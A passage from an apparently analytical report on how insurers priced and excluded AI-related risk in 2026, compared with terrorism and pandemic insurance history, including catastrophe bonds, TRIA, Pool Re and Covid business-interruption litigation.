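These weaknesses could eventually cause correlated losses. A thief can copy encrypted data today and keep it until a way to read it appears. If one method then unlocks data from hundreds of companies, their customers may all sue in the same year over thefts that took place years apart. Hines (2026), in *AI finds theoretical flaws in the encryption standard*, advised brokers to raise this danger when clients renew their policies. Her article appeared the day before the joint statement and concerned the post-quantum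 standards, which are unaffected according to the statement. But the danger of delayed decryption applies to older cryptography as well. A policy might pay according to when the thief copied the data, when someone decrypted it or when the victims made their claims.

### Exclusions spread while cyber prices fell

Allen and others who see a retreat can cite events outside cyber insurance. Gallagher Re's analysts said insurers had to price uncertainty after Mythos, and Verisk was drafting exclusions for AI agents by July. CSIS expects AI exclusions could become normal at the next renewals. On this view, insurers responded to AI as Gen Re would advise, by changing policy wording but not prices.

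However, the timing of the exclusions fits poorly with jumps in capability. Verisk's first generative AI exclusions were public by October 2025, six months before Mythos, and took effect in January 2026. Lawsuits and a lack of claims data could explain them as well as any advance in capability. The exclusions for agents came later, but by then firms were also giving agents more work, which is a reason to exclude agents even if the models had stopped improving.

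The exclusions have also spread mainly in liability insurance, while a model that finds software flaws is most directly relevant to cyber insurance, where prices fell and cover broadened. This is roughly what you would expect from Williamson's account of an unchanged arms race, at least for the first six months.

Past claims may be a poor guide in either market if insurers do not know which losses involved AI. Allianz Commercial warned in November that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because other losses are hidden in cyber, liability, and directors and officers policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). An insurer might pay for a fraudulent transfer without ever learning that the caller's voice was a deepfake. Its total claims would still rise, so its prices could eventually reflect the loss, but it would not know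 which customers to charge more or what to exclude.

### What cyber catastrophe bonds did

Catastrophe bonds are another place to look for signs that insurers and investors fear a large AI loss. An insurer or reinsurer sells the bond to investors, who receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers that feared a correlated loss might sell more of these bonds, and investors who feared one would demand more interest or refuse to buy.

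S&P Global Ratings counted only one new cyber catastrophe bond in 2026 by mid-July, a $35 million deal from the reinsurer Hannover Re called Cumulus Re, which pays out after major cloud outages. It was the third in a series, each larger than the last. No first-time issuer entered the cyber bond market in 2025 or 2026, and AXIS and Swiss Re did not renew their bonds. Cyber bonds made up just 0.19% of new catastrophe bonds by value in 2026, which implies that new catastrophe bonds of all kinds totaled about $18 billion.

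Investors may have been less nervous than these figures suggest. S&P Global Ratings says there were few deals mainly because insurers could buy ordinary reinsurance cheaply and didn't need them. It finds that investors are growing more confident, although uncertainty about extreme losses still makes them cautious. They also dislike having their money locked up while slow cyber claims are settled.

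In July the investment manager Man Group judged that existing cyber bonds could withstand the turbulence around Mythos because of how they were structured (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). The general design of these bonds supports that view. According to S&P Global Ratings, investors prefer deals that pay only when losses from a single extreme event pass a high threshold, not for the total cost of many small attacks. Suppose a bond starts to pay when one event costs the insurer $500 million. If AI doubles the number of $250,000 claims from small attacks from 200 to 400, the insurer loses another $50 million, but the investors lose nothing.

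The same design leaves investors exposed to the case that worries Kalinich and Gen Re, in which one fault causes thousands of claims at once. A bond's survival through a busier year of ordinary attacks is not evidence that it could survive such an event. The bonds would also make little difference to the industry afterward, because $35 million is tiny compared with the $8 billion that a single insurer could owe in Gen Re's example.

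### Did plentiful capital hide the effect?

AI may have made insurers more worried in 2026 while abundant capital pushed prices down. The premium formula shows how this could happen. When all 1,000 policies share one cause of loss, the premium is about $89,000 if the event has a 1% chance and capital costs 8%. Suppose an AI advance raises the chance to 1.5%, while abundant capital leads investors to accept a return of 5%. The premium then falls by 28%, to about $64,300, even though the event has become more likely.

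Capital was plentiful. Marsh attributes the fall in prices to strong profits, excess capital, cheaper reinsurance and higher investment returns. Natural catastrophes cost insurers $92 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 29% below the ten-year average, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Fall to Lowest 9-Month Level Since 2019* (2026). Property insurance, which has little to do with software flaws, became 10% cheaper in the third quarter. In cyber reinsurance, Gallagher Re found that prices for contracts covering an insurer's total losses above a set amount fell about 32% in January and about 32% again at the US renewals in April (Hinton, 2026, *IGI Backs A Cyber Reinsurance MGA Built To “Lead”, Not Follow*).

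If AI had worried insurers nonetheless, cyber prices should have held up better than the rest of the market. Marsh's index shows some sign of this. In late 2025, cyber prices fell three percentage points more than commercial insurance prices as a whole. They fell two points less in the second quarter of 2026 and one point less in the third. However, a steep drop in property prices explains part of the gap, and the US cyber market had begun to level off before Mythos. Cyber prices had also been falling since 2023, after ransomware caused a sharp rise, and could not keep falling at the same rate indefinitely.

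Insurers raise prices or withdraw cover when they expect losses soon, even if capital is plentiful. Liability insurance prices rose 1% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 because lawsuits and large settlements pushed up prices in the US. CSIS reports that on March 5, during the war between the US and Iran, marine insurers withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz. They could see the danger, and war cover for ships can typically be cancelled within days. Cyber insurers usually have to wait for the annual renewal to make changes, and even then they mostly cut prices.

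Abundant capital therefore explains only part of the calm. Insurers usually raise prices when their payouts clearly rise, and that had not happened. It had not happened before Mythos either. In November 2025 an industry source told S&P Global (2025) that no loss had yet been critical enough to push prices up, despite several high-profile cyberattacks that year. Better security may also have kept claims down, and S&P Global Ratings credits faster detection, stricter requirements for customers and greater investment in defence. If those explanations are right, the 2026 advances did not greatly increase insured losses in the short run, and insurers who ignored the warnings have so far been right to do so.

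### What the next renewals or a large loss would reveal

Many reinsurance contracts renew on January 1. The big price falls that Gallagher Re recorded were for contracts that renewed in January and on April 1, 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7. January 2027 will be the first main renewal date at which reinsurers can take account of Mythos, the break-ins, the PHP flaws and the cryptography findings together.

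A general rise in prices would be weak evidence of an AI effect. Stronger evidence would be cyber reinsurance becoming more expensive while property reinsurance kept getting cheaper, or reinsurers accepting ordinary cyber claims but putting new limits on losses from a shared model or cloud provider. Prices could also rise simply because insurers had cut them too far. Two forecasts of possible increases do not depend on another AI advance. James Dominguez of Gallagher Re said in April that cyber insurers' prices might start to rise in late 2026, and S&P Global Ratings now sees possible US increases in the second half of 2027, according to *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026).

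Concerned insurers might keep prices low in January but limit their cover through exclusions and sublimits. Regulators or brokers would therefore need to compare the wording of the contracts as well as the price, particularly the most that each would pay after one event.

A large correlated loss would be a harsher test, partly because reinsurance might pay for less of it than the plentiful capital suggests. According to Gen Re, reinsurers that take a fixed share of an insurer's cyber business often cap their losses at around 300% of the premiums they receive. Cyber insurers pass on about 39% of their business on average. If the insurer in Gen Re's example did the same, its reinsurer would receive $58.5 million in premiums and owe at most about $176 million. Without sublimits, the insurer could face the rest of an $8 billion loss itself, unless it had bought other protection. The full $8 billion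 would be more than half of the nearly $15 billion in premiums the whole cyber market collected in 2025.

Such a loss would change beliefs about risk and destroy capital at the same time. In the earlier example, the premium had fallen to $64,300 because capital cost only 5%. If the cost of capital rose to 12% after the disaster, the premium would more than double to about $133,200, even if insurers still put the chance of another event at 1.5%. If they also raised that estimate, the premium would rise further.

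Froot and O'Connell's method could help separate the two causes. Suppose a fault at one model provider causes the loss. If insurers raise prices or add exclusions mainly for firms that use that provider, they have probably changed their view of its model. If they also charge more to firms that use a different provider, they may fear that its model has the same weakness. But if property insurance for warehouses that use no AI also becomes more expensive, lost capital is the more likely reason.

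## How terrorism cover disappeared and returned

Insurers have twice stopped covering terrorism within months of an attack, first in Britain after an Irish Republican Army bomb in 1992 and then in the United States after September 11, 2001. Both governments set up a public backstop to restore cover. The American scheme was meant to last three years but is still running after 24.

### Britain after the Baltic Exchange bomb

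In April 1992 the IRA bombed the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in London's financial district. Commercial reinsurers then abandoned the terrorism market, The Independent reported, and many insurers withdrew too. The OBR, Britain's fiscal watchdog, explains in *Government-guaranteed insurance against systemic risk* that attacks on commercial property could be very expensive and that insurers had little idea how often they would happen. City AM's *Pool Re* adds that losses came in quick succession.

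In December 1992 the government agreed to act as reinsurer of last resort. Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer owned by the insurers that use it, opened in 1993. That April the IRA bombed Bishopsgate, a street nearby, and the claims exceeded Pool Re's first-year premiums by £140 million. Pool Re has never called on the government, even for those claims.

The British bombs cost insurers far less than September 11 did. Pool Re has paid only £634 million, unadjusted for inflation, for 13 attacks since it opened. Reinsurers may therefore withdraw cover after a fairly modest loss if they expect more losses.

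An insurer that belongs to Pool Re sells terrorism cover to businesses and pays Pool Re to reinsure it. After an attack, the Treasury decides whether it meets the definition of terrorism in a 1993 law, which requires a connection to an organisation that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence a government (quoted in Pool Re, 2024). An attack by one person can qualify if the attacker has such a connection.

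The Treasury can certify small attacks as well as large ones. In March 2026 attackers burned three ambulances at a synagogue in north London, and the Treasury certified the incident. The claim was too small for Pool Re to pay anything, but it counted towards the insurer's retention for the year.

Pool Re (2026) lists the layers of money available after an attack. The table applies the March 2026 amounts to two hypothetical attacks, assuming each layer pays in full before the next one starts.

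| Who pays, in order | Most they pay | Attack costing £5 billion | Attack costing £20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member insurers | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| Catastrophe bond investors | £0.10 billion | £0.10 billion | £0.10 billion |
| Private reinsurers | £2.75 billion | £2.75 billion | £2.75 billion |
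| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion | £1.25 billion | £6.99 billion |
| Premiums Pool Re has already paid to the Treasury | £2.37 billion | Nothing | £2.37 billion |
| Treasury loan | No limit | Nothing | £6.89 billion |

Pool Re therefore counts £13.1 billion that would cover losses from an attack before the taxpayer had to pay. This probably overstates the protection, because £2.37 billion of it is money that Pool Re has already paid to the government. Pool Re's 2024 brochure says that the government can spend those premiums on public services, in which case the Treasury would have to raise the money again. Without those premiums, the total is about £10.7 billion.

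In the year to March 2026, members paid Pool Re £266.7 million in premiums. Pool Re paid the Treasury £233.1 million, made up of about half of those premiums and a quarter of its surplus. Its fund still grew because its investments earned £493.5 million, nearly twice its premiums, but a new scheme would have no such income.

### The United States after September 11

Before September 2001, standard American business policies covered terrorism, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). Insurers thought the risk so low that they did not charge separately for it. Like insurers with silent AI cover today, they were carrying a risk they had not priced.

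Early estimates of the insured loss from the attacks varied widely. Woodall (2002) put it at up to $70 billion in *Terrorism Insurance*, a January briefing for Congress. A month later, Hillman (2002) put it at about $50 billion, two thirds of which reinsurers would pay, in testimony also titled *Terrorism Insurance* from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. By May 2004 the industry expected to pay about $40 billion, according to GAO. Insurers therefore decided whether to keep covering terrorism before they knew what the attacks had cost them.

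In October 2001, insurers and reinsurers told GAO for *Terrorism Insurance* (2001) that they also did not know what to charge for cover against another attack. Reinsurers acted first. About 70% of the annual reinsurance contracts in force on September 11 expired on January 1, 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Reinsurers need no regulator's permission to change their terms, and few of the new contracts covered terrorism.

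Ordinary insurers could not drop terrorism cover as quickly as reinsurers could. Most states required insurers to get approval for their exclusions, and insurers generally had to wait for each customer's renewal and give 30 to 60 days' notice. Hillman told Congress that an insurer might need as much as a year after losing its reinsurance to exclude terrorism from all its policies. Until then, it would have to cover any terrorism losses without a reinsurer's help.

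ISO, which writes the insurance industry's standard forms, drafted a terrorism exclusion in October 2001 and filed it in every state. By February 22, 2002, 45 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had approved it. The five states that had not approved it (California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas) together made up more than 35% of the American commercial insurance market.

### What the exclusion left in place

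ISO first proposed to exclude every loss from terrorism. State regulators objected, and ISO narrowed the wording so that insurers would still pay if an attack caused no more than $25 million of insured damage in total. If the total was higher, they would pay nothing, not even the first $25 million. A shop owner's claim for $200,000 of damage could therefore depend on how badly the attack had damaged other people's buildings. Liability policies also excluded attacks that killed or seriously injured 50 or more people.

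Regulators accepted this mainly to keep insurers solvent after reinsurers withdrew. State officials told GAO that a $25 million loss would threaten the survival of any one of 886 companies, about 44% of those selling commercial insurance.

State laws kept some cover in force. Nearly every state prohibited insurers from excluding particular causes of injury from workers' compensation, which pays employees hurt at work. In about 30 states, property insurers had to pay for fire damage whatever had caused the fire. Estimates suggested that fire had done a substantial part of the damage at the World Trade Center, so even with the new exclusion, insurers in those states would have had to pay part of a similar loss.

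Hillman collected examples of the terms businesses could get in early 2002. A New York broker found only $100 million of cover for a group of office buildings that had previously had $500 million, and at twice the total price, which made each dollar of cover ten times as expensive. A property company whose $1 billion policy had expired in October 2001 found one insurer willing to quote for terrorism, with a limit of $25 million.

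The operator of a Midwestern airport needed $500 million of war and terrorism cover but was offered only $50 million, for a premium of $1 million. Ignoring expenses and the cost of capital, the insurer would break even at that price if it paid the full limit once every 50 years. That rate seems high for one Midwestern airport, so the price probably also reflected the insurer's uncertainty. GAO looked for firms in difficulty and could not verify every account, so the examples do not show what a typical business paid.

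Other business insurance became more expensive but remained available. One developer's premium rose from $1 million to $5 million for a policy covering each of its buildings for up to $300 million, and the new policy excluded terrorism. By Froot and O'Connell's test, insurers had probably both lost capital and changed their view of terrorism, although commercial insurance prices were already rising before the attacks.

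In November 2001, the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a backstop, but Congress did not agree on a law for another year. By then, some lenders had refused to finance buildings without terrorism cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) took effect on November 26, 2002, nearly 11 months after most reinsurers had withdrawn.

### How the American backstop pays

TRIA requires commercial property and liability insurers to offer terrorism cover to their business customers. The customers may decline it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

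Before the government pays anything, the Treasury secretary must certify the attack as an act of terrorism, which requires at least $5 million of insured losses. Insurers' combined losses from certified attacks in the same year must also exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays its own losses up to a retention equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the scheme. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer pays 20%, which the U.S. Treasury's *Study of Small Insurer Competitiveness in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Marketplace* (2025) calls the co-pay.

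Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premium has a $700 million loss from a certified attack. It pays the first $200 million, which is its retention, and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $100 million. The insurer pays $300 million in total, and the government pays the other $400 million.

Congress has shifted more of the cost to insurers over time. The table shows how the scheme would have divided the same loss in 2003, its first full year.

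| | 2003 terms | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 7% of premium, or $70 million | 20% of premium, or $200 million |
| Insurer's share of the rest | 10%, or $63 million | 20%, or $100 million |
| Total paid by the insurer | $133 million | $300 million |
| Total paid by the government | $567 million | $400 million |

The Act also caps combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion a year. Above that, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its retention pays more. If certified attacks caused $150 billion of insured losses, a third of those losses could go unpaid unless Congress voted more money.

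Afterwards, the Treasury may have to recover what it paid through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, known as recoupment. It must do this when insurers' own payments fall below a set amount, based on the three-year average of all insurers' combined retentions. The Treasury must then collect 140% of the shortfall, or 140% of its whole payment if total losses were below the set amount. In the example, if there were no other losses, it would have to raise $560 million to recover its $400 million. Businesses that had declined terrorism cover would pay the surcharge too.

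Insurers collected $327 billion in premiums for eligible types of insurance in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*. Their combined retentions are therefore about $65 billion, although one attack would not normally reach all of them. If an attack cost $40 billion, as September 11 eventually did, the Treasury would have to recover everything it paid, plus 40%, so taxpayers would lend money but would not ultimately bear the cost.

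### Charging before or after an attack

Britain charges for its guarantee in advance, while the United States charges nothing until after an attack. A British firm that buys terrorism cover helps build the fund that would pay its claim, so the money is ready when it is needed. Pool Re can also charge more for property in more dangerous places. But firms pay every year even if there is no attack, which may put some off buying cover.

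The American method costs policyholders nothing extra in quiet years and leaves no large fund idle. But its surcharges come after a disaster, when businesses may be least able to afford them, and firms that faced little danger pay along with those that faced much more. This timing also means the surcharges give nobody a reason to protect a building beforehand.

The two systems are more alike for very large attacks. MGAA's *Pool Re* notes that the Treasury's support for Pool Re is a loan to be repaid over time. In the £20 billion example, Pool Re would have to repay the £6.89 billion from future premiums, much as surcharges would repay federal support in the United States after a certified attack.

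Charging in advance works best if a scheme has time to build reserves before a large loss. When the OBR considered a similar scheme for cyberattacks in 2022, it warned that Pool Re had spent nearly 30 years building its reserves and that a large cyberattack might come much sooner. The Bishopsgate bomb exploded in Pool Re's first year, before it had time to build those reserves. A public scheme for AI might face its first large loss just as early.

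### How much cover came back

American businesses started buying terrorism insurance again. The broker Marsh found that about a quarter of its clients bought it in 2003 and nearly 60% did in 2005. The Congressional Research Service now puts the share at around 60% to 80%, depending on how it is measured. For workers' compensation, the share is effectively 100%, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, because insurers cannot exclude terrorism losses.

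The price also fell far below the quotes of early 2002. American insurers collected an estimated $73.2 billion for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, or about $3.2 billion a year. That yearly average equals around 1% of the eligible premiums they collected in 2025. Insurers typically provide 30% to 35% of the cover without a separate charge, so some of it is once again an unpriced part of ordinary policies.

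These low prices are hard to interpret. No certified attack has occurred since 2002, which would make terrorism insurance look cheap and profitable even if insurers had misjudged the danger. Insurers also set their prices knowing the government would pay most of an extreme loss.

American insurers have taken back some of the risk, as the rise in their retentions shows, but investors have been slower. In July 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026) reported the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States. The bond provides $67.5 million of protection, less than 0.2% of what insurers paid for September 11.

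Private capital has returned more visibly in Britain, though slowly. Pool Re bought no commercial reinsurance until 2015, 22 years after it opened, according to RMS's *The 2015 UK Budget and Terrorism Insurance* (2015). It now buys £2.75 billion of cover, which it renewed in March 2026 at a risk-adjusted price 14% lower than before. Member insurers' combined retentions rose from £275 million before April 2025 to £536 million a year later. Pinsent Masons reported that Pool Re has also stopped offering contingency cover, which insures against cancelled events, because private insurers now sell it.

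Yet about 95% of small and medium-sized British firms have no terrorism insurance. Standard property policies exclude it, which many owners do not realise. In April 2026, Pool Re began offering a discount to insurers that include terrorism cover as standard for small firms at little or no extra cost. The contrast with American workers' compensation suggests that a backstop can make cover available without getting people to buy it, and that what the standard policy includes may matter as much as the backstop.

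### Whether the American scheme is still needed

Congress meant TRIA to be temporary. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2004) describes it as a way to give insurers time to develop their own arrangements before the Act expired at the end of 2005. But Congress renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and it now expires on December 31, 2027.

Both chambers of Congress want to extend the federal terrorism insurance backstop to 2034. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 on June 29, 2026 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026), and the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two bills set different thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). The House bill would raise the minimum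 loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. This would make little difference to what the government pays, because it pays nothing until losses exceed $200 million.

Congress had not completed the terrorism insurance renewal by early December. The House scheduled another vote for December 8, according to Newsroom America, which lists the measure under the Senate bill's title.

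Supporters of the federal backstop argue that private cover still depends on it. NAIC, which represents state insurance regulators, says the backstop keeps insurers in the market by easing their worry about having too much at risk in one place. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, says construction projects need terrorism cover to obtain finance. Insurers gain from free federal reinsurance, so their support is weaker evidence than the regulators'.

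Supporters also cite the Act's expiry at the end of December 2014. Insurers had already filed exclusions that would apply if the backstop ended. Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* claims that these took effect automatically and made terrorism cover effectively unavailable nationwide. That is an overstatement, because workers' compensation insurers could not exclude terrorism. Congress restored the scheme within two weeks, so the lapse does not show whether insurers would have resumed selling the cover at a higher price.

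Critics argue that cheap public reinsurance discourages private insurers from replacing it. The US Treasury warned in 2005 that extending the Act unchanged would probably crowd out private capacity. Critics also regard the free guarantee as a subsidy. Their case has become stronger in one respect, because insurers have accepted much higher retentions since 2005 and most customers can still buy the cover.

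But that does not show that insurers could manage without any backstop. The Congressional Research Service points out that the market looks fairly healthy with federal support, which is weak evidence of how it would behave without it. Congress could learn more by continuing to raise the retention in small steps and watching whether insurers stop offering cover in the centres of large cities. Britain has done something similar by letting insurers choose higher retentions while keeping the guarantee above them.

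### How far AI resembles terrorism

CSIS compares the failure of a widely used AI model to terrorism and pandemics because it could cause correlated losses. The exclusions for AI and terrorism also seem to have developed similarly. Insurers had been covering both risks without pricing them, ISO drafted a standard exclusion for each, and most states quickly allowed insurers to use them.

However, insurers excluded terrorism after what was then the largest insured loss in history, and after reinsurers had stopped sharing the risk. They filed their AI exclusions when no comparable AI loss had occurred and cyber reinsurance was getting cheaper. State regulators who approved the terrorism exclusion mainly wanted to keep insurers from failing. Regulators had much less reason to fear insurer failures when they approved the AI exclusions.

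The AI exclusions also restrict small claims more than the terrorism exclusions did. Under ISO's 2002 wording, insurers still paid for terrorist attacks that caused up to $25 million of damage. ISO's generative AI forms have no such threshold, so an insurer that uses the broadest one can refuse a $50,000 injury claim as well as a catastrophic one. Regulators won the terrorism threshold by objecting to ISO's first draft, and they could ask for something similar for AI. But a threshold based on total damage would be harder to apply to a faulty model, because its errors might appear at thousands of firms over many months.

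The history of terrorism cover offers some evidence of how insurers respond to warnings before a large loss. American insurers knew that reinsurers had abandoned terrorism cover in Britain in 1992. Terrorists then bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Yet in 2001 American insurers still included terrorism in standard policies without charging for it. If insurers responded to AI in the same way, a capability jump that caused no large loss would change their terms very little.

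This history may make insurers less complacent about AI, and many already have exclusions ready. In 2001, ISO and the states took about four months to get a terrorism exclusion approved in most of the country. After a large AI loss, insurers with approved forms could skip that step, and customers might lose cover faster than in 2002, even if insurers had done little before the loss.

Governments could find out how much insurers stand to lose before a large loss happens. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. This exercise could show that many insurers depend on the same model provider. It would be less useful for estimating how often a disaster might happen, which insurers also could not do for terrorism in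 2001.

RMS, a company that models catastrophes, describes terrorism cover as insurance against the failure of counter-terrorism. Because counter-terrorism is the state's job, taxpayers have a reason to share the cost of an attack that the police and intelligence agencies failed to prevent. The safety of an AI model depends much more on the private company that built it, so the British and American terrorism schemes are a weaker precedent for using public money to pay for its failures.

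## What pandemics and cyberattacks did to insurance

Terrorism cover returned once governments agreed to pay for losses from the largest attacks. Cyber insurance recovered from a surge of ransomware claims within about three years, without any such agreement. Most American firms never had cover for income lost in a pandemic, and insurers still generally exclude it. Congress never passed the backstop that was meant to bring this cover into the market.

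### An exclusion written 14 years early

In July 2006 ISO filed a new exclusion for losses from viruses and bacteria. SARS had spread through several countries between 2002 and 2004, and bird flu was causing new alarm. ISO's Larry Podoshen (2006) told insurers in *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* that property policies had not been paying for contamination by disease, but that "the specter of pandemic" might lead customers to claim for it anyway. The standard pollution exclusion already mentioned contamination, but some courts read it narrowly, so ISO wanted an exclusion that named viruses and bacteria.

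Under the new wording, insurers would not pay for loss "caused by or resulting from any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" that can make people ill. The exclusion applied to every part of the policy, including cover for lost income and for closures ordered by the authorities. Claims Journal (2006) reported that a second organisation that writes standard forms filed a similar exclusion that November with a bird flu pandemic in mind.

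For 14 years, few customers had reason to care about virus exclusions, and by the end of that period the vast majority of American commercial policies contained one. The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026 also came before any comparable loss.

### Why most American claims failed

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a firm loses when it has to stop work. Firms normally add it to their property insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Business Interruption Insurance and COVID-19* (2021) explains that the stoppage must result from direct physical loss or damage. If a fire closes a factory, the insurer pays for the lost income until the owner can repair the building. A restaurant that a governor closed in March 2020 had an intact kitchen and dining room, so its insurer could refuse to pay even if the policy did not mention viruses.

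Some policies also cover closures ordered by a public authority, for about four weeks. But the order usually has to respond to damage at a nearby property, typically within a mile, and orders meant to prevent infections did not meet that condition.

By November 2020 American businesses had made 210,454 claims related to Covid-19. Insurers had closed 84% of them without payment and 2% with payment, according to NAIC figures in *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021), a report by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group whose members come mainly from finance, law and universities. Insurers had paid $420 million in total. Roughly ten million small businesses had business interruption insurance, so at most about one in 50 claimed. The Committee infers that few owners were confident their policies covered a pandemic.

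Frost's *Insurers not out of the woods on COVID BI "brushfires"* cites a University of Pennsylvania count of 2,328 lawsuits filed by policyholders. Of the cases decided at the dismissal stage by mid-2021, insurers had won 90% in federal courts and 51% in state courts. Most of these victories rested on the lack of physical damage, so insurers would probably have won many of the cases even without the 2006 exclusion.

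Two rulings from the North Carolina Supreme Court show when the exclusion did matter. On December 13, 2024, the court decided that Cincinnati Insurance owed cover to a group of restaurants. Their policies had no virus exclusion and covered "physical loss", an undefined term, as well as damage. The court reasoned that losing the use of a dining room counted as such a loss. The same day, it ruled against the clothing retailer Cato because its policy from Zurich excluded contamination by viruses. Carrier Management reported that North Carolina's was only the second state high court to side with a policyholder. Nearly 20 others had found no cover.

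### Why many British policyholders won

Some British firms had bought extensions to their insurance that did not require property damage. According to Taylor Wessing's *Supreme Court rules in favour of business interruption insurance payouts* (2021), these extensions covered income lost because of an infectious disease at or near the premises, or because a public authority had closed the premises. Insurers refused to pay Covid-19 claims under these extensions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brought a test case so that thousands of small firms would not have to sue one by one.

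The High Court examined 21 sample wordings and found at least some cover in 12, according to JD Supra's *A new approach to causation*. In January 2021 the Supreme Court went further in the policyholders' favour. The main dispute was over causation. If a pub's policy covered disease within 25 miles, its insurer could argue that the government would have closed every pub in the country even without any cases in that area, so the local cases had not caused the loss. That reasoning would make each claim weaker as the disease spread further.

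The court rejected this argument. 36 Group's *Supreme Court Judgment on FCA’S Business Interruption Insurance Test Case* (2021) explains that one case of Covid-19 within the radius was enough. The judges also overruled *Orient Express*, a 2010 decision that insurers had relied on heavily. The FCA expected this to help future claims for storms and floods that damage a wide area. It found that, as a direct result of the case, insurers later paid more than 36,000 small businesses £1.5 billion, or about £42,000 each.

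The insurers had probably priced these extensions for local outbreaks. But the wording did not exclude local outbreaks that were part of a wider one, so the extensions also covered part of a national disaster. An insurer that now sells cover for AI errors could make the same mistake if its policy does not say what happens when one error affects thousands of customers.

### More than insurers could pay

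In 2020 legislators in 11 American states and Puerto Rico proposed bills that would make insurers pay for Covid-19 closures regardless of policy terms. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, replied that small businesses were losing $255 billion to $431 billion a month and that paying them would bankrupt the industry. Carrier Management reported that insurers used this estimate to lobby successfully against the bills.

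An interested party produced the figure early in the pandemic, when closures were strictest, and included firms with no business interruption insurance. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation counted only the 30% to 40% of small businesses that had this insurance, which lowered the exposure to between $76.5 billion and $172.4 billion a month. The credit rating firm AM Best estimated $150 billion to $200 billion for firms with fewer than 100 employees, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Two Months of Retroactive Business Interruption Coverage Could Wipe Out Half*. Hartwig (2021), an economist who had also written for APCIA, told the Senate that losses across the whole economy might have reached $1 trillion a month at the peak.

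American property and casualty insurers had $847.8 billion of capital at the end of 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance and Unexpected Risks* (2020). The table shows how long that capital would have lasted if insurers had paid each estimate in full, ignoring tax and new premiums.

| Estimate | Loss per month | Time until the capital ran out |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on Capital Markets Regulation: small firms with this insurance | $76.5 billion to $172.4 billion | 5 to 11 months |
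| AM Best: firms with fewer than 100 employees | $150 billion to $200 billion | 4 to 6 months |
| APCIA: all small firms | $255 billion to $431 billion | 2 to 3 months |
| Hartwig: the whole economy at the peak | Up to $1 trillion | Less than a month |

The estimates differ by a factor of 13, but insurers could not have paid even the lowest one for a year. Their capital also had to cover hurricanes, car crashes and fires. The September 11 attacks, by comparison, cost about 11% of the industry's capital at the time, and foreign reinsurers paid much of that. In a pandemic, reinsurers everywhere face claims at once, so the Congressional Research Service saw no unaffected region that could send capital to the others.

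### The pandemic backstop that Congress did not pass

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act (PRIA), modelled on the terrorism scheme. Insurers that joined would have to offer pandemic cover with their business interruption policies. If insured losses passed $250 million, each insurer would pay its own losses up to 5% of its eligible premiums. Above that, the insurer would pay 5% of its losses and the government 95%, up to a total of $750 billion a year.

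These terms were much more generous to insurers than the terrorism scheme's. In the earlier example, an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premium and a $700 million loss paid $300 million after a terrorist attack. Under PRIA it would have paid $82.5 million and the government $617.5 million. The bill also had no recoupment provision, so taxpayers would not have got the money back through later surcharges.

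Insurers' trade groups still opposed it. The Committee calculated that insurers would owe at least $37.75 billion if losses reached the cap. The cap and retentions would also reset each January, even if the pandemic continued. Joining was voluntary, and if only a few insurers joined, they would bear the whole private share of the loss, so each had a reason to wait for the others.

The trade groups wanted the government to sell the cover itself. Under their plan, a firm could buy protection for up to 80% of its payroll and operating costs for three months, and a presidential declaration would trigger payment. The government could have owed as much as $1 trillion. Chubb argued that private insurers could carry some of the risk and proposed that they pay part of small firms' first losses. The dispute over whether pandemics are insurable was largely about a small share of the risk, because even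 Chubb's plan limited insurers to $15 billion at first and $30 billion after 20 years, or 4% of a $750 billion programme.

The 2020 bill expired without action, according to Kramer Levin's *Reintroduced PRIA Legislation Would Provide Federal Backstop for Future Pandemics*. Maloney introduced another in November 2021, which also did not pass. Insurers' opposition probably mattered, but by then Congress had also found another way to pay. Its Paycheck Protection Program, which gave forgivable loans to firms with fewer than 500 employees, had disbursed $762 billion by April 2021, more than 1,000 times what insurers had paid on Covid-19 claims by November 2020. Some governments also supported trade credit insurance.

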